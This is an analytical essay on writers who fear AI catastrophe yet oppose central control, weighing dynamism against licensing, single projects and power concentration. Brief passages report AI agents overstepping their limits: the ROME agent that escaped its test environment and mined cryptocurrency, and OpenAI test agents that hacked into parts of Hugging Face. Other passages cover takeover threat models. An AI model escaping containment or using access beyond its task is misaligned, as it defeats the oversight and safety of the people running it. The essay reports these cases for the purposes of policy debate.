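# The case for decentralized adaptation among writers who fear AI catastrophe

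## Who these writers are and what they reject

Decentralized adaptation is a position on how to govern artificial intelligence. Its supporters think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction or the loss of human control over events. But they oppose letting one person or a small group make the decisions about the technology, and they place more trust in many separate people and institutions that notice problems and correct them step by step. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has given the position its clearest vocabulary. Its other main figures are Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI.

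Fearing AI catastrophe while opposing central control looks odd at first, because if a technology might kill everyone, it seems natural to want an agency that decides who may build it, or a treaty that bans it. In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that publishes long podcasts, Rob Wiblin asked Ball how he could share so many of the worries and still oppose most efforts to gain control. Ball answered that his big concern was lock-in, an early choice of rule or institution that becomes very hard to reverse and might produce the very world everyone wanted to avoid. Toner (2025) makes a related argument in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*. She thinks a society that averts the worst by massively concentrating power has not succeeded, because it has lost the open future it was trying to protect.

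Both answers treat control itself as a danger. Whether they are good enough depends on how large the original danger is, and these writers disagree about its size more than their shared policies suggest.

### The dangers and the proposed controls

Catastrophic misuse means people using AI to cause mass harm, for example with a pathogen or an attack on infrastructure. The safeguards developers train into a model give little protection once anyone can download it. In *Which Future?* (2026), the scientist Michael Nielsen cites a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open language model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

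Loss of control means AI systems acting against human interests in ways people can no longer stop, with outright takeover as the extreme case. Most of the worry is about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at all or nearly all cognitive work. Such a system would not need malice to do harm. Nielsen compares it to humans, who have wiped out many species because it was convenient.

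Concentration of power here means a few people, firms or agencies using AI to gain lasting dominance over everyone else. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, ranks this as the largest and most serious category of risk in the long run.

In gradual disempowerment, people hand work and decisions to AI until their own wishes hardly affect what happens, even if they still vote. This happens without a coup or a single moment of defeat. In the dark version that Ball sketched for 80,000 Hours, AI does nearly all the cognitive work, a few rich people collect rents from whatever chokepoints they own, and most others get by in something like a gift economy.

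In response to these dangers, people worried about AI have proposed several kinds of central control, policies that let one or a few people or organizations decide who may build, release or use advanced AI.

Licensing would require developers to get official permission before they train or release the most advanced models. Toner traces the 2023 push for licensing to a paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, that offered it as one of several options. The policy people most worried about existential risk then treated it as their standard recommendation for months. That August, she co-organized two workshops on how licensing could work and concluded that it was not feasible, at least at that time.

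A single supervised project would replace competing laboratories with one, under national or international oversight. The attraction is that this project could slow down without being overtaken by a rival if it neared human-level AI before solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. An overseer would also have only one organization to watch.

Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous AI capability from spreading beyond a few approved holders. It conflicts with the release of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

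A pause or ban would stop work on the most advanced systems, temporarily or indefinitely. Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in September 2026 and that Jean-Luc Mélenchon echoed him in France. Somebody would have to enforce a ban, so it might not take power away from everyone equally, and these writers worry about who the enforcer would be.

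### Who belongs

This group consists of writers who take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously enough that it changes what they recommend, but who reject lasting central control as the answer.

None of the three main figures has come out against every delay or rule. Toner wants some precautionary friction before companies release frontier models openly. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin criticized proposals to delay or pause AI as incomplete because they only buy time, and asked what people plan to do with it. Ball goes furthest. He told Berruezo that governments should work out how to slow AI development in case they ever need to, and suggested possibly holding back advances in intelligence for six to twelve months while researchers make models easier to monitor. He also warned that a badly designed power to slow AI could become a tyrannical power grab.

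Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, is usually the fourth person named. This report includes him on the basis of Toner's one-sentence description of him.

| Writer | Stated belief about the risk | What the writer rejects | What the writer prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Catastrophic misuse or misaligned AI could end any open future; she gives no number (Toner) | Licensing, a drive toward fewer projects or just one, and nonproliferation as the main defence | Transparency, whistleblower protection, outside audits, open models with some friction at the frontier, defensive technology |
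| Vitalik Buterin | About 8 to 9 percent for an outcome as bad as extinction, as of 2024 (80,000 Hours) | Handing all power over AI to one organization or an AI world government | Defensive technology, tools that pair people with AI, and in time brain-computer interfaces |
| Dean Ball | Superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent; a rogue model unlikely (80,000 Hours); concentrated power the largest long-run risk (Ball) | Ambitious early regulation, and dominance by any single actor or small set of actors | Broad individual access to AI, with narrow collective action on a small class of serious risks |
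| Jeremy Howard | Takes the potential power of advanced AI seriously (Toner) | Centralized power, which he ranks as a worse risk than misaligned superintelligence | Toner names no programme |

Buterin's estimate was around 10 percent in 2023. He lowered it slightly a year later, mostly because AI had improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before. That reason held only until later in 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Ball found the model striking enough to revise his views on regulation.

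Wiblin suggested to Buterin that the dispute over AI is less about technical forecasts than it appears, and more about how far people trust authority. Buterin agreed, and mentioned that he comes from Russia. That would explain why two people who both put the risk of doom near 10 percent (as Wiblin and Buterin roughly did) can want different things. One may see a powerful overseer as the lesser evil, while the other sees it as a second way to lose everything.

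### Ball's probabilities

Ball is the hardest of the four to classify. He told 80,000 Hours that the chance of something he would call superintelligence in the next 20 years was "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%", and that it would likely arrive in five to ten years, or a little longer. He meant a system robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains. He doubts that such a system would be almost godlike, able to do whatever it can imagine, because some problems require access to the physical world and societies take a long time to replace their equipment.

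He then rated the risk of a model going rogue and becoming an enemy of humanity as low but not zero, mainly because of incentives. An AI that wanted resources and power would see that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses, and that war is expensive and destroys more than it gains. So it would probably try to create enormous economic value. This argument seems right but incomplete. Businesses behave well partly because they need customers, workers and courts, and an AI that could do without all of them would have less reason to trade.

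By spring 2026 Ball had a fuller argument, which *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a critical reply, quotes. Ball writes that taking over the world would require capital, dealing with systems that even a superintelligence could not predict, knowledge that people deliberately hide, and getting past many human checks. He therefore has "high confidence that AI existential risk is highly unlikely". The reply addresses these obstacles one at a time. On capital, it cites ROME, an agent built by Alibaba-affiliated researchers that escaped its test environment during training and started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. On hidden knowledge, it cites nine engineers at the chipmaker TSMC who used their phones to photograph confidential diagrams of a manufacturing process.

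Ball's claim was about all the obstacles together, so these examples don't refute it. But present-day agents and ordinary human thieves already get through some of them, which makes the obstacles look easier to get past than he needs them to be.

People with this view give little weight to AI catastrophe if it means machine takeover, but they clearly take it seriously if it also covers misuse, concentrated power and gradual disempowerment. Ball has moved further toward taking it seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI's own test agents hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The next month, Ball cited the incident as a case of agents going beyond their assigned tasks and wrote that people are right to worry about what superintelligent AI outside human control might mean for their institutions and their lives. He added that anyone who pretends decentralization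 solves every problem is ignoring a risk that should by now be plain.

He also concedes that his larger outlook might fail. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, he attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably displace people as the driving force of society. But he said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

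So Ball belongs to the group if catastrophe is defined broadly. But because he doesn't strongly fear rogue AI, his case is weak evidence that such a strong fear is compatible with trust in gradual correction. Buterin and Toner are better evidence.

### Employers and interests

Ball's job affects how one reads him. He joined OpenAI on July 6, 2026 as Head of Strategic Futures, leading a team that shapes the company's policy on frontier AI. He held that role in November, when he published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a version of the Harvard lecture. He announced the move in *That Untravell'd World*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. There he said he would remain a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He also promised that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his personal writing, though some limits would apply to subjects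 such as litigation and unreleased products. His essays on the company's site carry a note that the views are his.

OpenAI is one of the companies that a licensing regime would bind, and it competes with the makers of free models. Francis (2026), in *American AI May Not Survive Chinese Open-Source*, describes a controversial post in which Ball suggested that Washington might end up with a "soft-ban" on foreign open-weight models, using regulatory pressure and uncertainty about the rules to discourage companies from using them. Francis presents this as a prediction, which doesn't mean Ball wanted the policy. Still, it would help Ball's employer, and it would conflict with his defence of open source as a check on corporate power, which he says first brought him into the field.

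His job at OpenAI can't explain his basic position. He began writing against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, in February 2024, more than two years before the company hired him. His more recent judgements about what the leading laboratories can safely manage among themselves deserve extra caution, though.

The others have attachments too. Buterin's reputation rests on Ethereum, a technology designed to work without a central authority. Its market value was about $450 billion when he gave his 2024 interview. Toner was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and some critics still describe the dismissal as a plot by people obsessed with safety. She rejects that account and says the board acted because Altman was not consistently candid with it.

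### Close neighbours

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend much the same policies as Toner. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience, which is society's ability to withstand, respond to and recover from harm, and opposes nonproliferation. But unlike Toner, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They therefore fail the first condition, and their position poses no puzzle, because if AI is a normal technology, the normal ways of handling technology should be enough. Toner and Buterin can't use that argument, so they have to show that adaptation is still the better choice even though AI may be nothing like electricity.

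Accelerationists fail the first condition more clearly. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want to build AI as fast as possible and mostly dismiss talk of doom. Buterin used a set of cartoons to explain how his view differs from theirs. In the optimist's cartoon, a bear chases a traveller along a single road to a bright castle, so the only mistake is to slow down. Buterin keeps the bear but adds a fork in the road, with a dark castle at the end of one branch, so standing still and taking the wrong branch are both dangerous.

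Toner would not count an economy in which AI makes the decisions and people are dead or powerless as the open-ended order she is defending, however inventive it was or however fast it grew. Ball is also impatient with complacency. He mocked the suggestion that liability law takes care of misuse because the terrorist is liable for the pandemic, saying he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda.

Nielsen finds takeover by a rogue superintelligence plausible, but he worries most that superintelligence will uncover cheap, simple technologies capable of ending humanity, which he calls "recipes for ruin". In 2026 he described that prospect as distressing and very likely. He also meets the second condition. He thinks keeping such technologies in check will probably take a good deal of surveillance, and he wants technical design to enforce its limits, for instance through encryption that lets a DNA supplier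 screen orders without reading them. He calls reliance on trusted governing authorities "a single point of failure, and a recipe for authoritarianism".

Nielsen (2025) belongs to this group, but he has much less faith than the others in decentralized adaptation. In *ASI existential risk*, he says that humanity has mostly allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose, and that this has worked well. He expects this approach to keep working in the short term but finds it much harder to defend over the medium term, because it assumes that AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to keep up. He still prefers work that builds governance and defences across society to work that makes AI companies more central, and he supports Buterin's programme of defensive technology, among other efforts. Asked what to do instead of the current approach, he writes "I wish I knew". He sees many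 small steps worth taking, but no complete route by which the decentralized strategy succeeds.

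## Dynamism and stasis as categories for AI policy

Toner took the term "dynamism", her name for the kind of society these writers want to protect, from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), a book about American politics in the 1990s. Postrel, who then edited the libertarian magazine Reason, used it for a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, in which order grows out of millions of separate decisions and nobody can say in advance what it will look like. She called the opposite ideal stasis, a regulated and engineered world whose supporters value stability and control. Postrel uses "dynamism" more narrowly than most people do. She means change through variation, feedback and adaptation, so people have to be able to try different things, find out which fail, and adjust.

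### What the distinction separates

Postrel begins her first chapter with a 1995 episode of *Crossfire*, a CNN show in which the left debated the right. The producers put Jeremy Rifkin, an activist against new technology, on the left and Pat Buchanan, a conservative host, on the right. The two kept agreeing, because both feared the high-tech economy and wanted the government to bring back the old one.

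Postrel calls people like them reactionaries, stasists who mainly value stability. Her other stasists, the technocrats, mainly want control, and some love technology. In 1984, for example, the politician Newt Gingrich marvelled at the personal computer but worried that so much uncoordinated enterprise lacked focus, and he wanted somebody to steer it. He praised Minitel, the French state phone company's system of terminals, which Postrel blames for stifling the internet in France.

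A taste for risk doesn't make someone a dynamist either. Postrel classes the moon landing as technocratic, though it was very dangerous. Caution can also be dynamist. In *The Bonds of Life*, a Reason article she adapted from the book, Postrel describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s were overfishing and sometimes fighting. Members of the local cooperative experimented for more than ten years until they had a rota that gave every boat two turns a year at each location. They restrained themselves with rules based on their own knowledge of the water, and a fisher with a better idea could still propose it.

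Toner thinks the distinction between dynamism and stasis explains the quarrels over AI safety better than the usual distinctions. Critics often call people in AI safety anti-technology, or "safetyists" who would eliminate every risk whatever the consequences. Neither label fits the people she knows, who adopt new technology early and like bets with a small chance of huge success. She thinks the critics are really annoyed by a preference for control among people in AI safety.

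Postrel's case against control draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run a complex system is scattered among everyone in it, so no authority can collect it all, and the people closest to a problem are usually best placed to deal with it. According to Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024), a newsletter essay on the book, Postrel adds that authority should be as dispersed as the knowledge.

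Her best illustration, in Reason, is Habitat, an online world that Chip Morningstar and his colleagues created in 1985 for owners of Commodore 64 computers. In theory the programmers made all the rules and could change any of them instantly, but a few players noticed that one machine sold dolls for 75 tokens while a pawn machine elsewhere paid 100 for them. They bought and resold dolls until they could afford crystal balls, which they resold at a profit of 12,000 tokens each, and Habitat's money supply grew fivefold overnight.

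Hayek's argument works best for matters of taste and local circumstance, and it is weaker for AI catastrophe. A pathogen that spreads easily is dangerous everywhere, and the people who know most about what a frontier model can do may all work for the company that built it. If so, Hayek's argument justifies getting information out of the company but does little to justify leaving the decision there.

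### Toner's argument

Toner's May 2025 essay is half criticism and half worry, and she wants readers to keep both in mind. In the critical half, she denies that AI safety is inherently stasist but sees a good deal of stasis in some of its favourite policies and in its general mood. She connects that mood with a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about inventions so destructive that only worldwide surveillance could contain them.

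Toner's examples have slightly different drawbacks. The preference for fewer AI projects has some support from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper she cites, which concluded that reducing the number of teams helps. But fewer projects means less competition, and so less chance that a rival will avoid the leader's mistake. Nonproliferation limits how many people can study a dangerous technology or build defences with it. Licensing comes closest to Postrel's description of technocracy, a system in which people with new ideas must justify them to boards and commissions.

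Toner also criticizes the habit in some AI safety circles of asking one another for a "theory of victory", meaning the end state they want and how they expect to reach it. She thinks working backwards from a goal is a fine way to plan, but the vast majority of the theories she has heard involve a single project building AGI (an AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work), and their supporters usually put off the question of what happens next. Toner hopes for a messy future with no end state, so a plan that stops at an end state seems to her to miss the point.

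She also credits the AI safety field, where more people were counting concentrated power among the existential risks by 2025. She names Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI whistleblower and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as a notable advocate of this view. The field has also taken some interest in her criticism. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI courses, recorded an audio version of the essay under its other title, *In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI*.

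Calling a policy stasist doesn't show that it is wrong. Toner expects AI safety people to answer that dynamism is no help if everyone is dead or powerless, and she agrees. So in the second half she adds the premise that human agency is a core part of dynamism. Postrel never argues for this directly, but Toner infers it from the book because she doubts Postrel would celebrate a world where rich corporations invent and compete while most people can't take part. An economy with AI in charge would fail for the same reason. The inference seems fair. Near the end of her introduction, Postrel echoes a Disney designer in writing that the evolving future "is for humans", though she doesn't develop the point.

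That premise lets Toner describe machine takeover, entrenched human power and gradual disempowerment as threats to an open future. She sees preventing them as only the first step. People would still need an arrangement that leaves room for decentralized experiments and risk-taking, and she thinks it will probably differ from today's world as much as today's world differs from feudalism.

The premise lets a dynamist support some restrictions on AI. But an official could use it to defend almost any restriction, including a single supervised project, as a protection of human agency. Toner rules this out by also counting safety achieved through massive concentration of power as a failure. That leaves her with two dangers to avoid and no formula for how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

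### Postrel's five rules

Postrel favors a few general rules that change slowly and, within them, many specific rules that people choose and can opt out of. In her view, McDonald's may standardize its menus everywhere as long as it has competitors. By the same logic, an AI company could impose strict rules on its own staff and still belong to a dynamist order.

| Postrel's rule | An example from Reason | What Toner connects with it |
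|---|---|---|
| Let individuals and groups act on their own knowledge | In 1966 New York regulators wanted the hairdresser Vidal Sassoon to pass a test in methods he had rejected | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
| Apply to simple, generic units that people can combine in many ways | Internet protocols move packets of data whatever the packets contain | Nothing |
| Permit commitments that are credible, understandable, lasting and enforceable | Peruvians without secure title to their land could not mortgage it to finance a business | Transparency, whistleblower protection, outside audits |
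| Protect criticism, competition and feedback | Toyota cut a four-hour change of dies to three minutes after learning that Volkswagen needed only two hours | Transparency, whistleblower protection, open models |
| Provide a framework for nested, competing sets of more specific rules | Universities write their own codes, and students who dislike one can leave | Outside audits |

Toner claims only "some overlap" between the five rules and existing AI policy. For example, she supports defensive technology but can't easily place it under any of the rules, probably because they are about what people may do, while defensive technology is something people have to build, which takes money and effort as well as freedom.

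The empty row may be the most awkward one for AI. To explain the second rule, Postrel borrows an idea from the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who says contract law deals with two parties, A and B, whose nationality, age, race and sex are unknown. Nothing here requires A to be human, so an AI agent that signed contracts and paid its bills would qualify as well as a person would. Whatever Postrel would want, her rules alone could allow the busy economy without people that Toner rejects. Toner's premise about human agency adds something the rules lack.

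### Hard cases

Compulsory disclosure is the easiest policy for a dynamist to accept. A law requiring AI developers to publish their safety tests and report serious incidents would give outsiders information they could act on and criticize, and nobody would need permission to build anything. In Reason, Postrel approvingly quotes the technology writer Esther Dyson, who wanted people online to choose the rules that suited them, provided that services labelled themselves honestly and kept their promises. A disclosure law could still be stasist in its details. If it listed the exact tests every model must undergo, its drafters would be assuming that testing won't improve. A general duty to publish whichever tests a company relies on would avoid that mistake.

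A delay before open release is harder to classify. Toner supports some friction at the frontier, which she calls a narrow exception to the broader value of open models. During a delay, outsiders can't run or test the model, which goes against the first and fourth rules. The delay is meant to extend the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. In Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a podcast interview, she argues that society needs this time to build resilience.

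On Postrel's terms, how the delay ends matters a lot. Postrel attacks the US Food and Drug Administration's 1992 moratorium on most silicone-gel breast implants, which David Kessler, who headed the agency, defended by saying that the law required a positive demonstration of safety. If developers of open models faced the same burden, the delay could last forever, because nobody can prove that a model will stay safe after strangers modify it. A fixed six-month wait would at least end. But if the model could still help someone make a pathogen after six months, and no defence was ready, officials could not use the five rules to decide whether to extend the wait.

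Mandatory DNA synthesis screening would require every maker of custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. Part of this fits Postrel's fifth rule well, because a legislature could impose the duty and let suppliers compete over the method, such as the encrypted screening that Nielsen favours. The compulsory part doesn't fit. In Postrel's account, competing sets of rules work because people can leave one for another, but here that freedom is dangerous because someone planning an attack will look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

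Postrel does want the state to stop violence, and in Reason she credits the British authorities with enforcing the law against the Luddites. Screening goes further because it burdens many innocent customers before anyone has committed a crime. Whether that burden is justified depends on how many people one dangerous order might kill and how often screening would catch such orders, and a person can accept all five rules without having a view on either number.

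Chip export controls produce the sharpest conflict. Free trade is one of Postrel's favourite causes, and export controls treat buyers differently according to nationality, while Epstein's A and B have no nationality. By Postrel's rules the controls are plainly stasist. Toner's premise about human agency can support them. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she discussed reports that the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of next-generation Nvidia chips, and pointed out that the country bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. Companies argued that China would sell the chips if America didn't, which she called disconnected from reality because China couldn't make them. In June 2025 she published a post on the subject, *Building supercomputers for autocrats probably isn't good for democracy, actually*, in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*.

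So a dynamist who follows Postrel's rules would sell the chips, but one who cares most about human agency might refuse. The purpose of the controls also matters, and Toner told Wiblin there had been very little clarity or agreement about it. The controls are a form of nonproliferation if they are meant to keep advanced AI from a rival country permanently, and a check on concentrated power if they are meant to keep a huge computing cluster from an autocrat. Either way, they leave more of the world's computing power with the United States and its companies, which anyone worried about concentrated power should count as a drawback.

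### Objections and replies

Cases like these support the complaint that dynamism is too vague to guide policy. Toner partly concedes this, saying that aiming for dynamism may not be very different from aiming for "human flourishing" or "democracy". But she argues that the term makes the downsides clearer, since decentralization brings mess and risk-taking brings failures. Postrel also acknowledges a limit, saying that people can fully apply her general patterns to a particular system only when they understand it.

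This defence is good enough for some uses, because the concept helps a reader notice who would lose the ability to try something under a new policy and who could still correct a mistake afterwards. But ranking licensing against disclosure also requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which the concept doesn't provide. A dynamist who thought a catastrophe likely enough could reluctantly accept a stasist policy.

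Toner also admits that she has no solutions, writing "I don't really have them". This weakens her case less than it might seem to, because a complete plan for the future would contradict dynamism. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann said it would be unreasonable to ask in advance for a complete recipe for surviving technology. Von Neumann expected safety to come from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

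But the decisions have to be correct and made in time. Von Neumann wondered whether people could adjust fast enough, and he was hopeful mainly because humanity had come through similar tests before. Nielsen adds that some of his recipes for ruin might be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people have invented. He thinks the only protection against a dominant recipe would probably be to suppress the research that leads to it. Someone who believes such recipes exist can reasonably ask Toner for more than a general direction.

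Speed is a deeper problem for her. The institutions that made earlier technologies tolerable developed when change was slower. People cooperate more easily when they deal with one another repeatedly under stable rules, because they learn what others will do and whether cheating benefits them. If new technology keeps changing what each side can gain, they may never have the chance to learn this. Alvin Toffler similarly warned in *Future Shock* (1970) that accelerating change would disorient people and destabilize societies that failed to manage it.

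Postrel's own examples strengthen this objection. The fishers of Alanya needed more than a decade to find their rota, while their boats and the sea stayed the same. Her third rule depends on lasting commitments, and her fifth gives people time to write specific rules, compare them and switch. In Reason, she compares good rules to a building, where slow-changing parts, such as the foundation, limit what people can do with fast-changing ones, such as the furniture. Advanced AI could disturb the foundation by changing, for example, who can own property or whether governments still need their citizens' labour.

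Postrel knows this group of writers. The first episode of her podcast, *Dean Ball on AI regulation*, was a conversation with Ball when he was still a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. She seems to expect a gentler pace of change. In *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*, an August 2026 conversation with Brink Lindsey (2026), she guessed that the effects of AI would come slowly and be complicated, with winners and losers and some people moving from white-collar jobs to more physical work. She was talking about employment, so her guess doesn't address fears of takeover or engineered pathogens, but it does describe the conditions in which her rules work best.

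A better reply to the objection is that central institutions are also slow. Toffler expected technocracy to fail because its planners couldn't keep up. An agency that takes two years to write a rule has the same trouble as the fishers, and it tries only one rule at a time. So fast change is a weak argument for letting one body make all the decisions, and a stronger one for slowing AI down or treating it differently from housing and energy, where faster building changes life in fairly predictable ways.

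A dynamist can accept some of this, since Postrel wants the most basic rules to change slowly, if at all. *Notes on dynamism, power, & virtue*, a reading list that includes Toner's essay and work by Joe Carlsmith, Richard Ngo and Eric Drexler, has the similar idea of boundaries that allow stability without freezing the future. The difficulty is enforcement, because a society that decides together not to build smarter-than-human AI for now needs some way to stop a company that goes ahead anyway.

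## Concentrated power as a catastrophe in its own right

Stopping such a company requires giving someone the power to stop it. An authority strong enough to restrain every AI developer may also be strong enough to use AI however it likes, with nobody left to restrain that authority.

Some writers who fear AI catastrophe argue that central control leaves a few people with much better AI than everyone else has. They think those people will probably abuse their advantage or try to make it permanent. Advanced AI could help them succeed, so their rule might last as long as the damage from any other catastrophe. These writers conclude that anyone proposing a control on AI should consider whether it could lead to tyranny, as well as how many deaths it could prevent.

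### How licensing could concentrate power

Howard published an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). His essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper behind that year's push for licensing. He argues that nobody can guarantee that people will use a general-purpose model only for good, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on safety will therefore have to keep the model away from the public and allow access only through a restricted service. But the staff of a licensed company would still have the full model. They could retrain it for any purpose, study how it works inside and use it to build the next one, so their lead would grow.

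Howard expected everyone else who cared about money or power to want the full model too. A big company or a government could train its own for about $100 million, and others would try bribery, blackmail or theft. Ambitious people would look for jobs at the AI companies or on the licensing board, which he thought might become the most powerful group in the world.

He then argues that licensing would do the most harm in the case its supporters designed it for, where AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. Licensing would then give control of AI to an elite that even a violent revolt might not remove, because the elite would also have the surveillance needed to enforce the rules. If AI progress levels off instead, licensing would be a nuisance that protects a few established companies.

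That is a good argument, but some of the claims Howard made alongside it have aged badly. He wrote that society had time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent. He also held that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, so the law should regulate uses. But the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in the company's own tests.

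His case also has a tension. He says that models will leak regardless of the law because they are just files of numbers, but leaks would spread the power that he fears licensing would concentrate. His answer seems to be that companies, governments, criminals and people with the right contacts would get the full models, while the law-abiding public would get only the restricted service.

### Why the result might last

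In November 2023, in the essay that introduced his programme of defensive technology, Buterin explained why he thought AI might let rulers keep the kind of excessive power that many past rulers had lost. He quoted a Chinese proverb about the emperor being far away to illustrate the limits on a ruler's control. Even a despot had limited attention and had to rely on officials and soldiers, who could ignore offences or refuse orders. AI could read everything that surveillance collects, and robots could replace the soldiers. Buterin pointed out that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country, with no remote province where opponents could regroup.

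Buterin thought such a regime might stay locked in forever. His argument can't prove that, because dictators die, their heirs quarrel, and a rival country may have robots of its own. But even a tyranny that lasted several centuries would belong in the same calculation as a terrible pandemic.

Buterin also distrusted small groups with good intentions. His example was the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. He thought the company's structure had given a few unaccountable people the power to make a huge decision based on secret information, and he called the result an abject failure.

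That month Buterin also asked his followers online whether they would rather see one group get a monopoly on advanced AI or see everyone wait ten years for it. He ran nine polls, each naming a different monopolist, including companies, governments and an international body. A majority chose the delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small and his followers are not typical of the public, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion. They do suggest that people who dislike central control may mind a ban less than a monopoly, and Buterin wondered whether an outright ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licensing.

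### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo came to share this worry as a member of the AI safety community. He fears loss of control most. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he called it more likely than not if the current race continues. He used to believe that openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would make rivals race harder, and that the best protection against a villain with AGI was for good people to build it first.

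He had given up both beliefs by April 2025, when he published the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He thought rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and he expected even good people to be tempted. For example, the leaders of a successful project might fear a trial over the risks they had taken, and ask their superhuman AI how to avoid one.

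The essay describes a company that builds AGI and keeps it secret for months. A few dozen people try to find out whether they can trust the system, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials decides which of their warnings to take seriously. The company has a reason to tell the president early, because a president who already shares the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress even though Stalin knew about it.

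If Kokotajlo is right, a secretive central project makes tyranny more likely and a misaligned AI harder to catch, which removes much of the reason for accepting concentrated power. He would rather have at least ten thousand outside researchers testing the systems, under monitoring, and the public reading and criticizing the company's case that they are safe. He still wants to keep the models themselves away from terrorists, so he is defending open scrutiny, which is less than Howard wants.

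In July 2026 he and five co-authors published *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. The United States and China would agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. They would also publish what happens in the data centres that train new models, helping companies elsewhere catch up.

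Kokotajlo told Lawfare the next month that having many companies isn't enough if they are all in one country. He called that "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalize them. Under his plan, each government would regulate its own companies and check on the others, with no global regulator.

The plan is hard to classify because it combines a strict limit on AI with an attempt to disperse power. It would still require control of the chip supply, foreign inspectors in data centres, and a way to destroy newly built data centres if the agreement collapsed. The governments running these controls would have a great deal of power themselves. Kokotajlo's team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does.

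### The case for fewer developers

People who want fewer AI projects, or only one, have good reasons. *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 paper that Toner cites, models several teams that all want to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. The danger in the model also grows when teams know more about one another's progress. Kokotajlo's transparency could therefore make things more dangerous if the teams were still racing, which is why his plan depends on an agreement to stop.

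Each project is also another chance to build a misaligned superintelligence, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Careful laboratories can't make up for a careless one unless they can stop whatever it builds. A single project would be easier to oversee and would have fewer security systems for a thief to break into, and the government could put its best people on defending them.

The market does not reliably disperse power either. Howard himself describes how the leading companies use their models to build better ones and get more data as they gain users. Buterin has seen the same problem at Ethereum, whose developers try to prevent any one program from running most of the network. It took deliberate effort to reduce the share of the largest program, Prysm, from above 70 percent to under 45 percent. He expects a balance among superintelligent AIs to be much less stable, since the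 strongest might improve itself and gain a permanent lead. If one company would otherwise dominate, a public project accountable to courts and a legislature could be less tyrannical.

Ball's answer to corporate power is open models. A company that raises its prices or slants its answers will lose customers if they can run a model nearly as good themselves. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. In an ordinary market, that is close enough to keep a company in check. But Kokotajlo thinks it might take only a few months to a year to get from fully automated AI research to superintelligence. At that pace a six-month lead could be decisive, so open models are a weaker check on a company that wins an intelligence explosion than on one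 in an ordinary market.

### One Western project or several

The most careful comparison of the two sides is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on what would happen if Western countries merged their AGI efforts. Western companies would race each other less. The effect on the race with China is unclear, because pooling all the computing power might give the United States a bigger lead and more time to slow down later, or it might prompt China to do the same. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would be harder to steal from but also a more valuable target.

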